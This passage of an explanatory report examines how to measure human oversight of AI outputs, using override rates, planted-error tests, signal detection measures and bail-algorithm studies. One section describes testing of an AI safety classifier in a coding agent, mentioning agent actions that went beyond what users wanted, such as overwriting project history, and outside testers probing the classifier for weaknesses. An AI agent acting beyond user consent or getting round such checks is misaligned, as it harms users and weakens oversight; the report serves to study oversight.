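Override rates become more useful once an organisation has separately measured the AI's error rate. Since false alarms can only add to the override rate, a reviewer's detection rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer rejects 0.5%, that reviewer catches at most a quarter of the errors. A reviewer who rejects nothing catches no errors, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* concludes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing, even if the process document says they are.

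That conclusion needs enough cases. Reviewer A, who is excellent, would reject nothing in 50 cases about 22% of the time, but the chance of rejecting nothing in 500 cases is less than one in a million. The base rate must also come from the kind of cases the reviewer sees, because an error rate measured on difficult test questions may be far too high for routine work.

The share of items opened gives a similar upper limit. A reviewer who opens a random 30% of items and approves the rest unseen will catch at most about 30% of the errors. A reviewer who can tell which items look suspicious could catch more by opening those. As the Cigna dispute illustrates, an organisation also has to decide what counts as opening an item, because looking at two codes on a screen is different from reading a patient's file.

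Sudden changes in the override rate are informative too. Suppose a software update doubles the AI's base rate from 2% to 4%. Reviewer A's override rate would rise from 3.0% to 4.8%, which would give anyone watching the log good reason to investigate. Reviewer B's would rise only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The override rate changes by *H* − *F* times the change in the base rate. An organisation that knew the error rates of two versions of its AI could therefore work out *H* and *F* from its existing logs, provided that both had stayed the same. But they may well have changed, because a newer version can make errors that are harder to spot.

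Usually nobody has measured the base rate before and after a sudden change, so the change is only a reason to look further. A falling override rate could mean that the AI improved, that the reviewers got tired, or that a manager told them to stop overriding, as some managers in Poland's employment service did.

Differences between reviewers are hard to interpret unless their cases are comparable. In ProPublica's figures, three medical directors denied roughly 121,000, 80,000 and 63,000 claims in the same two months, but they may have received different numbers of claims. If an organisation assigns cases at random, each reviewer gets about the same mix, and a lasting difference in override rates must come from the reviewers. If one rejects 2% and another 8%, they would decide at least 6% of the same cases differently, and one of them would be wrong on each of those cases, though the log doesn't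 show which. With only 200 cases each, a difference of four rejections against eight could easily be luck.

Written reasons for overrides help to locate problems. In an example from *CHAP*, a reviewer at an insurer rewrites the AI's explanation of a decision but keeps the decision, and records that the original intent was preserved. If many such overrides concern the same policy clause, the AI may be reaching the right answer but explaining it badly. If reviewers keep replacing the decision, the clause may be ambiguous or the AI may lack information about the case. But the reasons are only the reviewer's own account, and may not even be that if the software lets people paste in prepared text.

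How often work is escalated to a person depends on the AI as well as on the people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review on 39.2% of its work and the other on 29.6%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds that safety peaks when less than all of the work is escalated, because reviewers tire.

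For agents that act on their own and hand over only when needed, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the handover, how long it is until someone competent has control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A log with reliable timestamps can supply all three. It can't show whether the agent handed over the right cases, because that again requires ground truth.

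### Targets that distort the log

These measures are most informative when reviewers have no reason to manipulate them. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes what can happen when a reviewer's job depends on one of these measures. Debby Day, a medical director, reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. The recommendations came from people rather than software, but her task was much the same as checking an AI's recommendations.

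Cigna's monthly dashboard gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters multiplied the number of cases of each type a doctor handled by its handle time, then divided the total by the hours the doctor worked. The result matched the productivity scores of 87% of the doctors on the dashboard. Under this formula, a doctor who spends eight minutes on every four-minute case scores 50%, and one who spends two minutes scores 200%.

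Day said she spent her extra time checking the nurses' work. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient's injury was to the hip. Catching that error could only lower her score. Cigna put her on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. Day and another former medical director said colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's denial text and moving on, which people at the company called "click and close". Day also said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

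Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough, independent reviews. It said the dashboard was mainly for planning staff numbers and that the reporters' copy was inaccurate, but didn't say how. It acknowledged that managers might use the score as "one data point" when a doctor differed greatly from their peers.

A target for overrides would cause the opposite problem. If a manager noticed that some reviewers never reject anything and ordered everyone to reject at least 5% of items, a reviewer could comply by rejecting every twentieth item unread. In the log, this reviewer would look more vigilant than reviewer A. The rejections would catch 5% of the errors by chance, but also discard 5% of the good outputs. At the prices used earlier, the errors caught would save $1.00 per case and the wrong rejections would cost $0.98, so almost the whole dollar spent on reviewing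 would be wasted.

The target would also make A worse. To get from 3% to 5%, A would have to reject about 200 more items in every 10,000. If A had no remaining suspicions and picked these items at random, nearly all of them would be good. Rejecting them would cost about $4,000 and catch, on average, less than one more error.

A target for edits is even easier to meet, because changing a comma counts as an edit. *CHAP* has a field that separates rewording from a changed decision, but it would reveal trivial edits only if reviewers filled it in honestly.

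## What happens when reviewers are tested with planted errors?

Review logs lack the right answers, so an organisation can plant known errors among the items under review and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports have tested X-ray screeners this way for at least twenty years, and researchers have tried it on radiologists, teaching experts and users of a coding tool. Detection rates range from 14% among people approving an AI agent's commands to almost 90% among airport screeners. The rates depend heavily on how obvious and how rare the errors are.

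### Threat image projection at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, which almost never appear. Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had added one. If so, the screener checks the image again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system logs each projected threat as a hit or a miss. Under EU rules, many airports make screeners with a low hit rate retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine.

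Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed how 728 screeners at a European airport responded to 1.2 million projected threats over four years. To find out whether the hit rate for projected threats predicts success with real ones, they compared it with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get a prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items. Those whose hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item than those with an average hit rate.

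However, screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of the auditors' items, so someone who catches 90% of projected threats probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones. TIP is therefore better for comparing screeners or tracking them over time than for estimating how many weapons get through.

The projected threats may be easier to find because some of them look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of TIP images. The screeners saw visual flaws in 24% of them, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They found the scenario unrealistic in 26%, and 34% of the images had at least one of the two problems. A screener who notices such a flaw gets credit for a hit without having recognised the weapon.

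TIP also did not measure false alarms at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied. The system reported only the total number of rejected bags without a projected threat, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the 100 ml limit on liquids. A screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. Some airports avoid this problem by showing screeners pre-recorded images of whole bags, some with threats and some without.

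TIP data can also show when screeners tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. The EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over such a period.

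### How to plant an error

Software can drop a gun into almost any bag, but in most other work someone has to prepare each error by hand. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this in the breast-screening service of an American hospital. Their study shows the steps of the method:

1. Build realistic cases. They chose 50 mammograms with a visible cancer, covering different types and levels of difficulty, and 50 that were still clear after at least two years. They gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and patient number. To test oversight of an AI system, an organisation would instead take good outputs and introduce the kinds of error that the system really makes.
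2. Insert them unannounced. Over nine months, they slipped the cases into the normal screening queue. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but did not know which cases were tests, and none reported recognising one.
3. Block their effects. They kept the test cases out of the official records, so that nobody acted on a diagnosis for a patient who didn't exist.
4. Record the response. They noted whether the radiologist recommended further examination and where on the image the radiologist marked a problem.
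5. Tell the reviewer afterwards. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. Those who missed a cancer got no such message. A workplace that wanted its reviewers to learn from the test would have to tell them about their misses too.

The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers and flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms. Evans and colleagues found the process laborious but suggested that a hospital could make it a routine part of its quality checks.

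### Separating skill from caution

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because reviewers can catch more errors just by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to oversight, separates a reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones (sensitivity) from their general tendency to reject (response bias).

The theory assumes that every output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that wrong outputs look more suspicious on average. The reviewer rejects everything above some threshold. With *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the two measures are:

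*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the average good output and the average wrong one, in standard deviations, and is zero for a reviewer who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, which is positive if the reviewer leans towards accepting and negative if they lean towards rejecting. These formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and wrong outputs.

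Reviewers A and B from the previous section both had an override rate of 3%. But Reviewer A caught 90% of errors and has a *d'* of 3.5, while Reviewer B caught 10% and has a *d'* of 0.6.

A low *d'* and a high *c* also call for different remedies. A reviewer with a low *d'* isn't picking up the signs of an error. Gaube and colleagues list several possible causes, including a poorly designed interface, too little time to look, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. If *d'* is reasonably high but *c* is also high, the reviewer notices some signs of error but lets too many errors pass, and it makes more sense to look at what happens to reviewers when they reject something.

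Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates in *EduPanel*. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them that some of its scores were fake.

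Each fake differed from the AI's original score by at least two points. The researchers made 34 of them, then threw out eight because the experts had no clear consensus to judge them against or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26, meaning that they rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They gave equally low ratings to 10% of the AI's correct scores. Since *z*(0.44) is about −0.15 and *z*(0.10) is about −1.28:

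*d'* = −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.13

*c* = −(−0.15 − 1.28) / 2 ≈ 0.72

The experts had a moderate ability to tell good scores from bad ones, and leaned towards accepting them. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also rejected about 29% of the correct scores. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

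The 44% also depends on how large the researchers made the errors. The experts caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. An organisation could raise or lower its detection rate by choosing easier or harder errors, so the planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones.

Dong and colleagues found that the experts often noticed a bad AI score without changing their own. The experts revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. They had already scored each video before seeing the AI's answer, so keeping their own score was often the best response to a bad AI score. But where an AI's score stands unless somebody changes it, noticing an error and doing nothing would leave the error in place. A planted-error test should therefore record whether the reviewer intervened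 as well as whether they noticed.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Claude Code lets an AI agent write code and run commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, the agent asks for permission before many of its actions. In August 2026, Anthropic switched the default on several paid plans to "auto mode", in which an AI classifier checks the actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment Anthropic used to justify the change.

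Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its figures imply the following breakdown:

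| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier caught 89%. With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The testers also added very little to the classifier, catching only six (5%) of the 116 commands it missed.

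Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when in the session each tester saw the command.

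Figures from real use are consistent with these results. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a routine command.

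The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake by an agent may be harder to recognise. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers feeling safe leaving the agent alone, since it reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

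Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected safe commands, which is the biggest gap in the results. If they rejected 3% of them, as users did in real sessions, their *d'* would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, their *d'* would be zero, and the 143 catches would be no better than chance. The classifier has no matching false-alarm rate either. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, but that test used different commands.

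### Should an automated check replace the prompts?

Another reason to replace the prompts, besides the experiment, is that many users had already stopped reading them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had set up a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. For these users, the classifier replaces very little human review. It also isn't affected by fatigue, and it lets people focus on plans and finished work.

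Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of task, and an AI model graded the harm.

One objection is that the experiment compared the classifier with people who click through prompts, rather than with careful reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Asking for fewer reviews might also make them better, but it probably would not close most of the gap, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

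A stronger objection is that the user knows what they meant, while the classifier has to infer it. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up the PR", and the classifier might treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A user who read the prompt would know they hadn't agreed to that.

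Even when a classifier replaces the human reviewer, someone still has to find out what it misses. Outside testers who attacked the classifier found weaknesses that Anthropic reduced but did not eliminate. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code can also return to manual approval, which leaves the decision to a user who may not have been following closely.

For routine commands, the case for the automated check is still good. A gap of 75 percentage points is hard to attribute to bored testers, and the separate 0.4% figure suggests that the classifier doesn't score well just by blocking everything. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. That makes sense only if people review more carefully when the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

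### When the AI gets worse

Planted errors can also show whether reviewers notice a system breaking down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last set, the on-screen display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

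The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. Because the AI was wrong every time in the last set and there were only two possible answers, they detected 58% of its errors and accepted the other 42%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The participants didn't do especially well when the AI was working, either. In the first set it was right nine times out of ten, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 90%. The participants averaged 81%, so they must have rejected about 10% of its correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all.

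Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Safety advice often recommends this, on the theory that people who have formed their own view will be harder to sway. It did not help overall, and in the last set this group scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The judgements people made before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as accurate throughout, though they became less confident in them. So they could still do the task, but some of them gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's.

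The laboratory experiment was small, and participants had little information about the patient. The sets always came in the same order, and the AI failed much faster than a real system normally would. Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last set from the effect of the mismatched display. They conclude that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed than individual doctors to spot a failing system.

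The mammogram experiment that the EDPS described found a larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the 27 radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound study.

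*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the heart-sound study, argues that executives who count human review as a safeguard should plant errors and measure how many their reviewers catch. To do that, they need to know how many errors to plant.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose that a team really catches 80% of errors and its employer wants to estimate this to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for a proportion *p* and a margin of error *E* gives:

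*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

The employer would need 246 planted errors. If it waited for natural errors instead, and 0.5% of the AI's outputs were wrong, it would need about 246 / 0.005 = 49,200 cases. Someone would have to check every case fully to find out which ones contained errors. This is the main practical argument for planting errors.

The formula treats every response as independent. In the EduPanel study, 12 experts made 312 judgements of planted errors, but there were only 26 different errors, so the result is less precise than it would be with 312 different errors. Anthropic's testers were all different people, which makes the group figure more precise, but each gave only one response, which is enough to learn almost nothing about any individual.

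Scoring individuals takes much longer. A reviewer who handles 100 items a day, two of them planted, needs 123 working days to reach 246 planted items. Buser and colleagues studied how many projected threats an airport needs to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for rough comparisons, required between 93 and 189 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year. For decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which required between 159 and 324. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than the number required for 0.8.

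The numbers rose because hit rates rose. As more screeners approached 100%, their scores differed less, and luck accounted for more of the remaining differences. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues suggest replacing more of the easy images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

Smaller tests can still set limits on a reviewer's miss rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact method that works for small samples. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Someone who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to 26% of errors, at 95% confidence. It takes 29 catches in a row to show that the miss rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. Very bad reviewing takes fewer planted errors to detect.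 Someone who catches none of ten has a detection rate below 26%, at the same confidence level.

Small tests also cause a problem for *d'*, because a reviewer may catch every error and *z*(100%) is infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number planted, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. They apply the same correction to false alarms, and argue that a test should always measure both whether reviewers catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

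### Why frequent planting can flatter reviewers

Planting more errors gives a result sooner but can also change the result, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a game whose players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

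Evans and colleagues found signs of the same effect among their radiologists. After the nine months of planted cases, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer:

| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught, *H* | 70% | 88% |
| Healthy cases flagged, *F* | 20% | 27% |
| *d'* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
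| *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

A hospital that ran only the laboratory test would have reported a detection rate of 88%, but the rate in daily work was 70%. The change in *c* shows that the radiologists were more willing to flag a case in the laboratory, and they also seem to have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue there. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

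The same thing can happen on a smaller scale in a workplace test. If an AI system errs on 0.5% of its outputs and the employer plants enough errors to make 10% of items wrong, the reviewers will probably become more alert. The measured detection rate would then overstate the share of errors caught by any team that doesn't get planted errors, and by the same team once the planting stops.

Planting errors may itself help reviewers find more of the real ones, at least while the planting continues. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below about 2%. A later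 experiment suggested that the extra displays helped because they made the target seem more common, not because of the feedback.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved at each letter roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra displays. If this carries over to the workplace, a pharmacist who often sees planted dosage errors may get better at spotting wrong doses but not at spotting a prescription for the wrong patient. The detection rate for planted errors would then overstate how often the pharmacist catches other kinds of errors.

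Reviewers who catch more errors can also raise more false alarms. Chen and Howe added so many extra targets that the share of displays containing a target rose from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, participants searched for shapes that resembled tumours. Those given the extra targets caught more of the ordinary ones than pairs of participants working without them, but also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets was about the same, so they had mainly become readier to say that a target was there.

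All of these studies involve searching images, and the results may differ for reading AI-written text or code. Even so, it is safer to plant few errors. Evans and colleagues added so few cases that the share of cancers in the queue rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, which they considered too small a change to affect the radiologists' alertness. The measured miss rate was 30%, but with only 50 planted cancers, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 19% to 44%. Each of the 14 radiologists saw only three or four of the planted cancers, too few to score anyone individually.

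## Do decisions get better when a human reviews them?

A reviewer who catches many errors can still make decisions worse by overriding good outputs. The teaching experts in the EduPanel study disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. If a reviewer with those rates had the final say on yes-or-no decisions, each override would either fix a wrong answer or spoil a right one. With an AI that gets a share *p* of decisions wrong, the reviewer would fix 0.44*p* of all decisions and spoil 0.10(1 − *p*). These shares are equal when *p* is about 18.5%, so if the AI errs less often than that, the organisation would make fewer mistakes without the reviewer.

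To measure whether review improves decisions, an organisation has to compare three ways of deciding the same cases. Here is an invented example:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 85% |
| AI alone | 92% |
| AI with human review | 89% |

The difference between the last two rows measures what review adds, and here review lowers accuracy by three percentage points. A manager who compared only the first and last rows would miss this, because accuracy rises by four points between them. That gain measures what the AI adds to the human. The organisation can claim that review improves accuracy only if the reviewed decisions are more accurate than the AI's alone.

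In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The experiments predate today's AI systems, so their average is mainly of historical interest.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the combination can disappoint. The study gave professional radiologists different amounts of information about their cases. They performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, but on average the AI's predictions did not help them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence. If a doctor and a program both react to the same faint shadow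 on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent readings would be. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a human or the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI assistance.

An organisation may want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in slides for a talk on AI-assisted decisions, observe that "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable." An organisation might also want a reviewer to make decisions fairer or to hear appeals. It could reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions in return for these benefits, but it should then measure them too. For example, it could count how many wrong decisions people appeal and how many of those it reverses.

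### The outcomes nobody sees

Three-way comparisons need ground truth, which some decisions prevent anyone from observing. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases can be labeled right or wrong.

When a judge detains a defendant, we can't see whether that person would have missed a hearing, so simple scores are misleading. A judge who detained everyone would have no missed hearings. If we scored only the released defendants, we would never count the people detained for no good reason. We couldn't score the AI alone either, because it would have released some people whom the judge detained, and we don't know what they would have done. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and banks with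 loans they refuse. Head scans avoid it because an expert can check the same scan again, whatever the first doctor decided.

Researchers have avoided the problem either by assigning the AI's advice at random or by studying courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random.

### Random advice in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases the arrested person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail, which the person must pay to be released. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The PSA is a points system based on age and criminal history,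 much cruder than modern AI, but the study's method would work for any system that gives advice.

The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's advice. They could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge didn't see it:

| | Judge did not see the advice (943 cases) | Judge saw the advice (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 344 (36.5%) | 335 (35.3%) |
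| Judge set cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Judge and PSA disagreed | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

Seeing the advice made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often but barely changed how often the judge set cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge whether the decisions improved by looking at two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then commits a crime, which the court can observe. The other is setting cash bail for someone who would not have committed a crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this second mistake, but random assignment lets the researchers estimate how much its frequency changes.

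Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without advice, judges release 750, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With advice, they release 720, of whom 590 stay out of trouble and 130 do not, so the first kind of mistake falls by 20. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. The judges with advice released ten fewer of them, so they must have set unnecessary cash bail for ten more. The advice therefore prevented 20 mistakes and caused ten. We still don't know the total number of mistakes in either group, only the difference between them.

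In the real trial, the PSA's advice made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. The judge agreed with the tool more often without becoming more accurate, so the rise in agreement was not a sign of better decisions.

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because the PSA alone did not decide bail for any group of defendants. In the group without advice, the PSA would have released 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows how they would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst results the PSA could have had. This range narrows as the judge and the PSA agree more often.

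The PSA alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, and it showed no clear advantage at preventing new crimes. For new crimes, the judge is clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. If unnecessary bail is given less weight than that, the results are inconclusive, although the PSA was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried. For new violent crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 0.35 in an earlier version of their paper, so the judge is clearly better even when the two mistakes count equally.

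The same method can evaluate an AI system that was not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the case data to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it too would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. Much stronger models now exist, and researchers could test them on the same cases without a new trial.

All these results come from interim data. The method also assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant their risk score and this changed how the defendant behaved.

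### Random judges in a large city

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges always saw the algorithm's advice. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

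Judges worked rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. This lets Angelova and colleagues estimate what would have happened to people whom a judge detained:

1. They take all defendants below some risk score, whom the algorithm would release if that score were the cutoff.
2. They compare the judges, who released different shares of this group, and plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. The researchers call either of these misconduct.
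3. They extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if every judge had released the whole group.
4. They repeat this for other risk scores, then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff where both release the same share of defendants.

Comparing misconduct rates at equal release rates matters because a judge can lower the misconduct rate just by detaining more people. Any remaining difference has to come from who gets released.

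Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone (with a standard error of six percentage points). Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. This estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

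These conclusions depend on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers would have had to consider the best and the worst case for every detained defendant, which would only have shown that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The estimates also assume that the line in step 3 stays roughly straight. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the best and the worst case for the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

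Another objection is that the judges may have been pursuing other goals. The law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91% of the judges still did worse.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, so the override rate would not have identified them. Years of experience didn't predict success either, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. In a survey, the more successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

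Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably score each judge, so the city would have trouble letting only its best judges override the algorithm. An employer with fewer cases and no random assignment would find it even harder to score its reviewers.

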